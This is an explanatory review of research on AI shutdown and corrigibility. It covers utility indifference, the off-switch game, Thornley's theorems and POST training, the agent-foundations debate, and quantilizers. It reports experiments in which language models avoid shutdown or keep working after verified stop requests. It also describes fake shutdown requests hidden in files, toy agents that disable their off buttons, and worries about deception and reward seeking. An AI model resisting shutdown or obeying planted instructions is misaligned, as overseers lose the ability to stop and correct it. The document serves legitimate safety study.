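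### What a good off switch requires

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. Such a system lets them alter it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and any system it builds is corrigible too.

They studied shutdown because it is the crudest kind of correction. They didn't expect anyone to fit their button to a real AI, but they wanted a problem small enough to state mathematically. An agent with a shutdown button should meet five requirements:

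1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds successors and sub-agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An ordinary goal conflicts with these requirements almost at once. Suppose a bookkeeping agent has a task worth 10 to it if it finishes and 0 if someone shuts it down first. There is a 0.3 chance that someone will press the button, and the agent can disable the button at a cost of 1. Its two options are worth

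$$\text{leave it: } 0.7\times 10+0.3\times 0=7,\qquad \text{disable it: } 10-1=9.$$

So the agent disables the button, because it can't finish the task once someone has turned it off. It does this even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

The developers could add a penalty of 5 for disabling the button. That option would then be worth only 4, and the agent would leave the button alone. But suppose the agent could talk the operator out of pressing the button, also at a loss of 1, and the penalty didn't cover this. That option would be worth 9. Soares and colleagues object that a penalty gives the agent a reason to search for gaps in the rule. They think it is a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if you expect the search to fail.

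### Paying the agent not to care

Another approach is to remove the AI's incentive to resist shutdown. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong looked for a way to make the AI indifferent to being destroyed.

In the bookkeeping example, the developers can add 10 to the agent's utility whenever someone presses the button. Leaving the button alone is now worth $0.7\times 10+0.3\times 10=10$. Disabling it is still worth 9, so the agent leaves the button alone.

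If the payment is below about 6.7, the agent still disables the button. If it is above about 11.4 and the agent can cause a press by giving up 1 unit, the agent will do so to collect the payment. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might behave badly on purpose to make people shut it down. As the agent gives up less by tampering, the safe range between these two values shrinks towards exactly 10.

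The right payment also changes as the agent's prospects do. If the agent wins a lottery, for example, it has more to lose from shutdown than before. So the payment has to depend on what the agent has done. Let $U_N$ be the agent's normal utility and $U_S$ a utility that rewards shutting down properly. For each action $a$, the payment is

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a].$$

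The agent then expects a utility of $\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a]$ whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it will shut down when someone presses the button, and that until then it will act exactly like an agent that is certain nobody will press it.

That certainty causes new problems. Suppose the bookkeeper writes a program to handle payments, and making the program obey the shutdown button would lower the bookkeeper's expected utility by 0.1. If it is certain nobody will press the button, it has no reason to include this safety feature. $U_S$ doesn't discourage leaving it out, even though a program that keeps moving money after a shutdown could do great harm. If the harm lowers $U_S$ by 1,000, the payment rises by 1,000 to compensate. The bookkeeper therefore expects 10 without the safety feature and 9.9 with it, however large the harm.

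For the same reason, it won't use any resources to repair a broken button. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online reference article, requires that the AI want to preserve its switch even when it can modify itself, but this method gives the AI no incentive to do so.

The agent can also have a reason to press its own button, because the formula treats a plan to shut down after bad news as though it prevented the bad news. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. If nobody has pressed the button, the coin must then have landed heads, so the formula gives this plan a value of 10.

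Soares and colleagues thought a better account of counterfactuals might fix the problem with the coin, but how to give one is an unsolved question in embedded agency. They expected the problem with successors to be harder, because the compensation that makes the agent indifferent to the button also makes it indifferent to whether anything else obeys the button.

### An agent that isn't sure what people want

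Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different source of the incentive in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot that cares only about what a person wants is considering an action, but doesn't know the action's value $U$ to that person. It can act immediately and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

If the person always judges correctly, acting is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$, turning off is worth 0, and waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, which is at least as much as either. For example, if the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10, acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 7. The robot lets the person switch it off because the person's decision contains information the robot lacks.

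This incentive disappears as the robot learns. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. With the probabilities above, waiting is still worth 6.5, so the robot waits. Once it is 99% sure that the action is good, waiting is worth 9.4 and acting is worth 9.8, so it bypasses the switch. The robot stops waiting when it is more than 95% sure, because it is then more confident in its own judgment than in the person's.

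If that confidence is justified, overruling the person helps them on average, but people mainly need an off switch for when it isn't. Soares and colleagues had made a similar objection in 2015 to agents that are uncertain about their utility. In their example, programmers tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The AI might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging them, because it isn't uncertain about the programmers' mistaken definition of its goal.

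Later analyses found other limits. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain will defer so much that it is too inefficient to be useful. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person can see everything relevant, and finds that the AI then has new incentives to disable the switch. For instance, an AI bookkeeper might have seen a contract, unavailable to the accountant, showing that a strange-looking payment is legitimate. If it expects the accountant to stop the payment by mistake, it can serve the accountant better by disabling the switch.

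### How general is the problem?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked whether these were flaws in particular designs or consequences of something more basic. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proved three theorems about agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions.

Let $U$ now stand for the prospect the agent faces if nobody presses the button, and $P$ for the prospect if somebody does. If the agent leaves the button alone, somebody presses it with probability $g$. If it interferes, that falls to some smaller $f$. It is choosing between

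$$(1-g)\,U+g\,P\quad\text{and}\quad(1-f)\,U+f\,P.$$

If the agent prefers $U$ to $P$, it will try to prevent a press, and if it prefers $P$, it will try to cause one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists six conditions for this theorem, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, except for the consequences.

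This argument would not apply to an agent with no preference between $U$ and $P$. But another theorem shows that such agents are rare if their preferences are complete, meaning roughly that any lack of preference is a tie that a small improvement can break. For example, an agent that is exactly indifferent between shutting down today and working until Friday will prefer to keep working if Friday's work becomes slightly more valuable. The payment of exactly 10 in the bookkeeping example was an attempt to create this kind of indifference, which Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, compares to a knife edge.

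Thornley's remaining theorem shows that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate the button. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit a day forever, and values each day's earnings at 0.9 times those of the day before. Everything it will earn from tomorrow onwards is worth 9 units to it now, so it would sacrifice up to 9 units to prevent an otherwise certain shutdown tonight. If the factor is 0.99, it would sacrifice up to 99. This is awkward for developers, who want agents patient enough to carry out long projects.

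### Dropping completeness

The theorems led Thornley to propose building agents with incomplete preferences. He gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint. No assignment of numbers to the three flavours can represent these preferences. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

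He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, which he shortens to POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST-agent that likes paperclips prefers making 100 of them before a Friday shutdown to making 50 before a Friday shutdown. But it has no preference between making 50 before a Thursday shutdown and making 100, or even a million, before a Friday shutdown.

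Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. He calls a precise version of this Neutrality+. The bookkeeper compares its options separately for each possible length.

| Option | Shutdown comes early | Shutdown doesn't come early |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 0 | 10 |
| Disable the button | −1 | 9 |

Disabling the button leaves the agent 1 worse off in both cases, and the agent places no value on making the better case more likely. So it leaves the button alone, and nobody has to calculate any compensation. The agent would do the same with almost any goal, so the method could work even if training had given it the wrong one. Thornley therefore presents the method as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make an agent that either does what people want or dislikes resisting shutdown.

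This guarantee depends on resistance having a downside for the agent. If disabling the button had no downside, the two rows would be the same, and the agent's preferences would not rule it out.

Decision theorists have a standard worry about incomplete preferences. Someone who holds mint with chips might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they started with. An agent that noticed this danger might complete its own preferences to avoid it. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, refusing the second swap because it已 made the first. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but he only needs it to be possible to train such an agent.

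### Training agents to be neutral

If the reward depends only on what the agent does in the current run, the agent normally won't learn to choose at random, because it can do equally well by always making the same best choice. Thornley's method runs the agent through the same situation many times and lowers its reward for repeating a length. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't avoid the penalty by alternating.

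Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this with very simple agents. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then used neural networks. Their agents move around a small grid collecting coins. In one grid, the run ends after two moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds a third. It can reach a coin worth 2 in the short run or a coin worth 4 in the long one. The reward for a coin of value $c$ is

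$$\lambda^{\,n-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m},$$

where $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $n$ is how often it chose this length in the previous $i-1$ runs. Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage of living longer. The number $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, so repetition reduces the reward. With $\lambda=0.9$ and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the short run three times gets 0.85 times the basic reward for choosing it again, and 1.17 times for choosing the long run.

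The team measured neutrality as the randomness of the agent's choice of length, in bits, so an even split between two lengths scores 1. They measured usefulness as the share of coins the agent collected out of those available for the length it chose. In grids they hadn't trained on, neutral agents trained by two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, and 0.74 for usefulness. Agents trained in the ordinary way usually settled on one length in each grid. The team was surprised that the neutral agents also scored 11% and 18% higher than these for usefulness, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from learning the training grids too closely.

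The more interesting experiment used two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training set had 2,048 multiple-choice questions, each offering good and bad versions of a short trajectory and a long one. The team then gave the models a new kind of question, in which they could give up some score to make a longer run more likely. For example, suppose a model will score 4 in a short run or 10 in a long one, with equal chances. If it interferes, it will score 3 or 9, but the long run becomes 90% likely. Interfering raises its expected score from 7 to 8.4, so an agent that maximises its expected score should do it. A neutral agent should not, because interfering lowers its score at either length.

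*Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports these results:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality on new tasks | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of interfering | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions on which interfering was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The models had never seen questions with uncertain outcomes during this training, so the change is evidence that training on how to choose between lengths can generalise to not giving something up to get a particular length. But the last row makes the result look better than it is, because language models usually pick their answers at random according to these probabilities. A Qwen that did so would still give something up to postpone shutdown on about three questions in ten.

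Llama may also have learned something somewhat different from Neutrality, which does not predict its continued reluctance to interfere in control questions where interfering gave a better score at every length. Qwen did much better on these controls. In an earlier version of the experiment, where a smaller Llama could influence a human overseer, training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

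All of these tests state the lengths and scores explicitly, and none of the agents could resist shutdown in the real world. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents and environments are simple, and that training an agent to be robustly neutral might be as hard as training it to want what people want. Thornley expects neutrality to be easier to train, because developers can observe a run's length directly and don't need to describe human values to reward neutrality.

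### Two objections to the proposal

Thorstad argues that the first theorem describes an agent that hasn't been asked to do anything. His dog would prefer to eat something disgusting it has found, but once he tells it to drop it, the dog prefers to obey. A request to shut down could change an AI's preferences in the same way. The request is evidence that something will go badly wrong if the AI continues, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason not to defy it. Such an agent would no longer satisfy the condition that tampering doesn't matter in itself.

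This is a good objection to using the theorem alone as evidence that shutdown will be difficult, but a weaker objection to Thornley's proposal, which is meant for agents that turn out not to care enough about people's wishes. Thorstad thinks an AI that doesn't always do what we want is very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. The theorem doesn't show how likely the second kind of AI is.

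His other objection, about performance, is that a perfectly neutral agent in a grid would extend its run only half the time, even if a longer run would let it collect many more coins. The team's measure would rate the agent as perfectly useful no matter how many coins it gave up. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that its measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense, because an agent that always chose the longer run would violate POST.

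Some of this loss comes from the grids, where each choice fixes the length of the run. Outside the grids, nearly every action leaves some chance of every length, and Thornley argues that a neutral agent can compare such actions and be useful, though he has not yet tested this. Some loss still seems unavoidable, because a neutral agent won't sacrifice anything to prevent its own accidental shutdown. If the server it runs on is about to fail, someone else will have to look after the server.

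*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) tries to combine the approaches. It adds an explicit shutdown instruction to a game in which the AI is uncertain about human preferences, and requires preferences about shutdown to be independent of preferences about the task.

### Do current models resist shutdown?

Current models sometimes keep working after an instruction to stop. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which thirteen models solved mathematics problems until they received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour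 in the three models they tested, which suggests the models were often confused about which instruction took priority.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-authored, tested seven recent models by inserting a shutdown request into records of work in progress. The models could check a digital signature to confirm who sent it. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the kind of work. The worst result for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still kept working, and a common explanation was that the task came first.

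When the researchers removed the signature check, the rate on those tasks rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, and Qwen for none. A model that readily obeys its operator may also obey a stranger if it can't identify who sent the request.

Neither experiment directly tests the theorems. A model that finishes its work because it misread a message or took it for a trick is not calculating that disabling the button is worth 9. But the second study identified a practical difficulty missing from the 2015 model, in which the agent always knows whether someone has pressed the button.

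### What the theory added

Progress on the shutdown problem is easier to check than progress on the rest of MIRI's theory, because each proposal can be tested against the five requirements. Anyone can verify that utility indifference meets the requirement to shut down on command but fails the one about successors. Critics of the theorems can also name the condition they reject, as Thorstad did.

POST, the leading proposal, still doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create sub-agents that resist shutdown, a requirement Soares and colleagues listed more than ten years ago. One of the researchers conceded this when a reader asked about it. He argued, however, that an agent could most easily copy itself, which would produce neutral copies, and that hiding what it was doing wouldn't be worthwhile. These arguments give some reason for optimism.

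The partial results are useful whether or not POST works. The field has a shared statement of the problem, proofs about which kinds of agent will fail, and a reward that makes small agents choose as intended. People who train models can try that reward now, though the evidence doesn't justify relying on it for a powerful agent. The more immediate advice from the experiments is that developers should give agents a way to verify a shutdown request. Developers should also check whether an agent actually stops, because in most cases of non-compliance on the benchmark tasks, the agent kept working without openly refusing.

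A builder and a breaker could probably have found many of these failures without any theory of ideal agents. The disabled button, the disobedient payment program and the coin are counterexamples to particular designs, and Soares and colleagues found them much as Christiano later recommended. But a breaker who had rejected a payment of 5 and then a payment of 20 would have learned only that those two payments fail. Thornley's theorems cover every agent that meets their conditions, so they show that adjusting the payment will almost never be enough. Those conditions are also the assumptions that a solution could give up. One of them is completeness, which someone repairing one design at a time would be unlikely to question. Questioning it led to a training method within a few months.

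The theory helps much less in establishing whether training has produced the agent it describes. A breaker would suggest a model that has learned to choose at random when a question lists the possible lengths of its run, and to protect itself when the question doesn't list them. That model would get a perfect score on the neutrality test. The theorems don't rule it out, because they start from an agent's preferences, and developers can observe only its choices.

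## Whether the concepts must come first

If developers can't identify an agent's goal from its choices, they could try looking for it inside the network, but nobody knows what a goal looks like in a billion weights. Because of difficulties like this, several researchers have concluded that we need to understand agency before we can find a reliable training strategy, but Christiano looked for one without that understanding.

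### Aiming at the Moon without calculus

Nate Soares's *2018 Update* pointed readers to Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* to explain why MIRI worked on concepts. The dialogue is set in a world where engineers have learned to build good aircraft by trial and error but have never heard of Newton's laws or calculus. Alfonso thinks a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing the rocket's nose at it and steering. Beth, who works at an institute much like MIRI, is fairly sure the rocket won't arrive, but she lacks the mathematics to say what path it should take instead.

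Beth studies how fast you would have to fire a cannonball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody is going to launch a spacecraft from a cannon. Beth agrees, but says anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she is alarmed that nobody can solve it.

MIRI treats the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill like the cannonball in its rocket analogy, as a simplified problem for working out basic concepts. This partly answers Daniel Dewey's complaint that theories of ideal agents don't apply to real systems, because MIRI never expected to install such a theory in an AI.

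The analogy assumes that agency has laws as simple as Newton's, which is disputed. Readers know that Newton's laws exist and are what Beth needs, but nobody knows whether agency has such laws. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that Newtonian mechanics would be useful for a first trip to the Moon but would leave many other problems unsolved. The dialogue also says little about why Alfonso can't launch a few rockets and learn from the misses. For AI, MIRI's answer is that the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again.

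### What confusion costs

Soares's own argument uses an example from mathematics rather than rockets. When he was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By age 20 he could reason about infinity because he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out, although he was no better at mathematics than the mathematicians of 1700. If someone worked out the concepts for agency, future AI developers could learn them too.

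Soares thinks people are still confused about words such as "optimization" and "aiming". For example, one reason not to fear a program that plays Go is that it reasons about a board and not the whole world. A hunter-gatherer who believed the forest was full of spirits, by contrast, was reasoning about the real world, despite knowing no physics. Soares couldn't say exactly why those beliefs count as a model of reality and a Go program's picture of the board doesn't, so he couldn't say exactly when some of the dangers begin.

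Developers can build powerful AI without first clarifying these concepts. Evolution produced human brains without understanding anything, and people use those brains to get ice cream and birth control rather than to have as many descendants as possible. Soares fears that gradient descent will likewise produce capable systems whose goals differ from the ones developers trained them to pursue.

Soares's examples from the history of science support him less than he suggests. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena, guided by intuitions that he could convey only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few equations. Archimedes did useful work in calculus many centuries before anyone made it a formal subject. In both cases the discoveries came first and gave later theorists something to formalise, though Soares is right that the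 formal theories then let other people build on those discoveries quickly and properly.

### Definitions that hold under pressure

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth (2022) gives a reason to think that confusion would be fatal, not just inconvenient. He starts from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. In his example, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless nails. They then rewarded it for weight and got lumps of steel.

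Developers who train an AI on human labels of good and bad outcomes rely on two such measures. The labels only approximate what is good, and the goal the network learns only approximates the labels. Either approximation may look fine until a powerful system optimises for it.

Wentworth doesn't think every measure has to break. Suppose engineers build a device that leaks a radio signal, and they make sure the leak has zero correlation with the secret data inside. An eavesdropper may still learn something by using more elaborate statistics. For a simple case, let the secret $X$ be $-1$, $0$ or $1$ with equal probability, and let the leaked signal be $X^2$. The covariance is

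$$\mathbb{E}[X\cdot X^2]-\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]=0-0\times\tfrac23=0,$$

so the correlation is zero. But anyone who receives a 0 knows the secret exactly, and anyone who receives a 1 knows that the secret isn't 0.

The engineers could instead require zero *mutual information*, which means that receiving the signal never changes the probability of any secret. Then even a very clever eavesdropper would learn nothing about the secret from the signal. Wentworth calls a definition like this a True Name, meaning a mathematical formulation that keeps working however hard someone optimises against it. He wants True Names for human values, or for a substitute such as corrigibility. He also wants them for optimisers and goals, so that developers could inspect a network for goals they hadn't intended.

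One commenter objected that real devices never have exactly zero mutual information, and that nobody could confirm it if they did. Wentworth replied in the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?* that Goodhart problems come from measures that fail to generalise, not from measures that are slightly inaccurate. Suppose a measure $v$ is always within $\epsilon$ of the true value $u$. If $x^*$ is the option with the highest $v$, then for any other option $x$,

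$$u(x^*)\;\ge\; v(x^*)-\epsilon\;\ge\; v(x)-\epsilon\;\ge\; u(x)-2\epsilon.$$

So if a rating is never wrong by more than half a point, the option with the highest rating is at most one point worse than the best one available, no matter how thorough the search is. The faked video in Christiano's first failure story does far more damage because its rating can be wrong by almost the whole scale. The reply makes True Names look more attainable, since a definition doesn't have to be perfect. But the definition's error has to stay small everywhere, including in untested situations that the AI itself may create.

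Wentworth accepts that people sometimes succeed without a definition. Competition and reputation gave people good nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of markets. But people also got markets and encryption badly wrong many times, and he thinks that with AI they might not notice the mistake until it was too late.

It is also hard to tell when someone has found a True Name, so a wrong definition could last a long time. Wentworth's test is to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever meets the definition also has the other properties people expect. Logical induction did well on the mathematical half of this test, but researchers have not agreed on a list of properties for agency as a whole. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) says his work is not really mathematics, whose theorems need not match anything in the world, or science, which tests theories against new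 observations.

### The argument in steps

Together, these writers make roughly the following argument.

1. Developers can build very capable AI without understanding how it works.
2. Strong optimisation defeats any strategy that relies on a measure with large hidden errors, and the failure may look like success at first.
3. Developers therefore need to know that a strategy is safe before they use it on a powerful system.
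4. They can know this only from an argument whose main terms, such as "goal" and "optimiser", have reliable definitions.
5. Researchers have to find those definitions by studying agency directly, before they can find a strategy.

Christiano could accept most of this. He looks for failures on paper because he doesn't want to wait for them to appear in a powerful system. But he would settle for a strategy that nobody can find a counterexample to, even without full definitions. The deeper disagreement is about whether the definitions must come before the strategy, and the conclusion depends most on the claim that they must.

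That claim also has the least support. The story about nails shows that bad measures fail, but not how people find good ones. Even mutual information came out of practical work, since Claude Shannon developed the underlying theory at a telephone company while studying how to send and encrypt messages.

Rice and Manheim write the case for agent theory as a logical expression. In symbols, it is

$$S\wedge M\wedge\big(I\vee(F\wedge U)\vee A\big).$$

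Here $S$ means that AI safety matters, and $M$ means that safety research based on machine learning is unlikely to succeed. The bracket lists three ways the theory could help: even an imprecise theory might be useful ($I$), researchers might find a precise theory and be able to use it ($F$ and $U$), or they might find one that predicts how any agent will behave ($A$). Someone who rejects $M$ can accept everything in the bracket and still see no need to put the concepts first.

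Critics have also attacked the bracket. Rohin Shah expects MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to build on. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it can support at least two further levels of reasoning, as when economists try to get from people's preferences to trade, and from trade to inflation. A theory of agency might have to support the design of an AI, and that design would have to support predictions about what the AI does. Richard Ngo objects separately that safety research on machine learning also clears up confusion.

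### Sharpening a problem by trying to solve it

Christiano proposes instead to start with a vague problem and use failed solutions to clarify it, as he thinks the early cryptographers did. The ELK report is the best evidence that this can work in alignment. Its distinction between a reporter that translates and one that simulates a person came from thinking about a training procedure and didn't require a definition of knowledge.

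The other reason to start with strategies is time. Soares wrote in 2018 that "haste is essential". His own argument implies that if developers can build powerful AI without understanding agency, they won't wait for researchers who need to understand it first.

MIRI responded by changing how it looked for concepts. Its researchers began building software to test their intuitions quickly. One theme was finding a replacement for gradient descent that would be easier to understand and align. Soares said the new work itself seemed to provide more guideposts than the old agenda had. So MIRI had also come to value trying things out, although it was testing ideas rather than strategies for training existing models. Because it kept the technical details private and its leaders had become pessimistic by 2020, outsiders can't easily judge how far the approach got.

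However, urgency isn't evidence that Christiano's approach will work. Alfonso is also in a hurry, but if he needs calculus to reach the Moon, launching sooner won't get him there.

### Safety from limiting the search

Demski agrees with much of Wentworth's argument but says it "sounds like magic". *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) offers a counterexample, the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor developed at MIRI. A quantilizer starts with actions that people might plausibly take, ranks them by a score, and picks one at random from the best few per cent.

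Suppose an AI bookkeeper considers 10,000 plans of the kind a competent human might suggest, all equally likely, and scores them by how healthy the books will look. One of the plans is a disastrous fraud, and it gets the highest score.

| How the AI chooses | Chance of choosing the fraud |
|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 0.01% |
| At random from the top 10% | 0.1% |
| At random from the top 1% | 1% |
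| The plan with the highest score | 100% |

More generally, if the AI chooses from the top fraction $q$, no plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was to begin with. So for any harm $c$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[c].$$

The developers can use this bound without saying what $c$ is, so they don't need to define fraud, catastrophe, or what people value. Demski likes this about the quantilizer, because every assumption about what counts as a catastrophe is another chance to be wrong.

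The score is not a True Name, because it fails when the AI optimises for it too hard. The quantilizer is safe only because it limits how hard the AI optimises. The quantilizer therefore refutes the idea that safety requires an exact definition of what people want. But safety may still require exact definitions of some kind, because Taylor had to define the amount of optimisation before anyone could limit it.

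The quantilizer is safe only if the human plans it draws from are very safe. If the AI chooses from the top 1% in a hundred independent decisions like this one, the chance that it commits fraud at least once is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If a firm wants a plan so good that people would think of it only once in a million tries, $q$ has to be about one in a million, and the bound then allows up to a million times the usual risk. A firm that limited its AI to safer values of $q$ would probably lose to one that didn't, so the quantilizer still has a failure story by Christiano's standard.

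### Letting failures choose the words

Demski proposes more broadly that the two aims belong to the same process. The builder tries to argue from a few plausible, clearly stated assumptions that a plan is safe, and the breaker looks for counterexamples. He sees this as cooperation, because both want a plan that works and each guards against a different kind of mistake.

At first both players speak informally. If the breaker can find only technical faults, that suggests the plan is plausible and needs to become more exact. Demski says that as the players fill in the details, they keep getting stuck on the same words, such as "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs", because they are confused about what the words mean. This gives them a reason to work on those concepts. He suggests that readers write down a vague but plausible plan for avoiding catastrophe and ask which terms they would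 have to define to judge it.

This would help with a weakness of agent theory, where nobody can tell how much work is left or which parts matter. Demski points out that the field has many recognised sub-problems but no plan that fits them together, so someone who solves one can't be confident the solution will be useful. He doesn't want researchers to give up projects they pursue out of curiosity. He warns that his description of the two approaches may not fit Christiano or MIRI exactly.

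The process doesn't have to assume the worst case. If a builder's plan requires at least one of ten coins to land heads, the breaker can object that all ten might land tails, which happens about once in 1,024 tries. That may be too often for a plan that humanity can try only once. With a billion coins, the chance is too small to matter. A builder can also make a plan more reliable by finding several arguments for it. If a plan depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being true, it has about a 73% chance of working. If any two of the three are enough, the chance rises to about 97%.

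Demski warns readers not to mistake a breaker's counterexample for a prediction. Researchers often worry about wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal, but not all of them expect it to happen. They worry because feedback can't rule it out. An AI that wants good feedback can behave the same way in training as one that wants what the feedback was meant to teach.

### The words ARC has not defined

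ARC's work is a good test of Demski's account because ARC began with strategies and postponed the concepts. It now relies on several terms it can't define, including "mechanistic". The usual explanation is a rule against trusting unseen behaviour. ARC's Mike Winer also explains it informally as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire against you. A single neuron can't deceive anyone, but checking neurons one at a time would miss deception that depends on how they interact. So the pieces have to be simple and independent.

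Nothing about a finished network is random, so it isn't obvious what "independent" means here. Winer explains that many of ARC's algorithms add up terms that are *subjectively* uncorrelated, and that subjective probability is the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. The gambler might give one party a 52% chance of winning an election and the trillionth digit of $\pi$ a 50% chance of being even, and treat the two as unrelated. But the gambler might think that two unproved conjectures in computer science are likely to be both true or both false. Winer allows that reasonable people can disagree about how closely such conjectures are related.

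This is the subject of logical uncertainty, and the gambler closely resembles the traders in logical induction. ARC set out to find a training strategy and arrived at one of MIRI's questions, as Demski's account would lead you to expect. But logical induction, MIRI's answer, isn't much use to ARC yet, because most of its guarantees hold only in the limit and an estimator has to finish within a fixed time.

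The missing definition of "mechanistic" hinders attempts to refute ARC's conjecture much more than attempts to collect examples that support it. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator can always match sampling. Sampling itself meets the conjecture's conditions on time and accuracy, so only the word "mechanistic" keeps the conjecture from being trivial. ARC could prove its theorem about random networks without a definition because its algorithm clearly isn't a form of sampling. But anyone who wanted to prove that *no* mechanistic estimator works for some network would have to know what counts as one.

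"Explanation" is also undefined. Winer's guess that it should be a kind of compression draws on an idea called sophistication. The shortest program that prints a random string is about as long as the string, even though the only important thing about the string is that it's random. Sophistication measures only the part of a description that captures structure. ARC hopes that something similar can separate what training has built into a network from what is arbitrary.

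Mechanistic anomaly detection is in a worse position, because nobody has defined "the right reasons" mathematically. Winer says he can't even begin to explain how the method would work. The missing concept has stopped progress, much as Soares would have predicted. ARC has mostly set the idea aside and works on problems it can state exactly. A researcher who insisted on settling the concepts first would not have had that option.

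### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, raised a different problem in the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He thought the method encourages researchers to abandon one approach after another because of speculative dangers, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The ELK contest illustrates his concern, since a winning strategy had to work in a world with nine awkward features at once.

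Turner's example is a network that has learned to predict and imitate data, which developers then reward for approaching diamonds. A breaker would say the network might learn to seek the reward itself. Turner conjectured that the network wouldn't start out with a detailed model of its own training. The first rewards could then connect its decisions to its concept of a diamond, and once it was pursuing diamonds successfully, little would push it to develop a desire for reward. He admitted this might be wrong, but he wanted researchers to locate the network's concepts and watch how training connects them to its decisions, so that they could learn which training conditions would make it true.

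Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument or to run the experiment, and that people who treat a counterexample as the end of the discussion are using the method badly. Turner accepted the distinction and said he was criticising the method as he remembered people practising it, not Demski's ideal version.

They still disagreed about how much an experiment could settle. Demski admitted to a bias against this kind of evidence, because he doesn't see how to draw confident conclusions about highly capable systems from today's networks. He compared it to working out the landscape beyond a hill by looking only at the near side. He argued that a large enough network might, from the start of training, contain a part that models the training process. Training would then have to favour the part that cares about diamonds over the part that cares about reward.

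Turner expected the network to learn the concepts before it modeled its training, because early learning builds on simple features, such as the edges in an image. The network might well model its training later, but its other goals would already be established by then. Demski said that a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded networks that model their training would basically solve the problem of deceptive AI for him. He doubted that either program length or circuit size was such a measure, and he knew of nobody who had found one.

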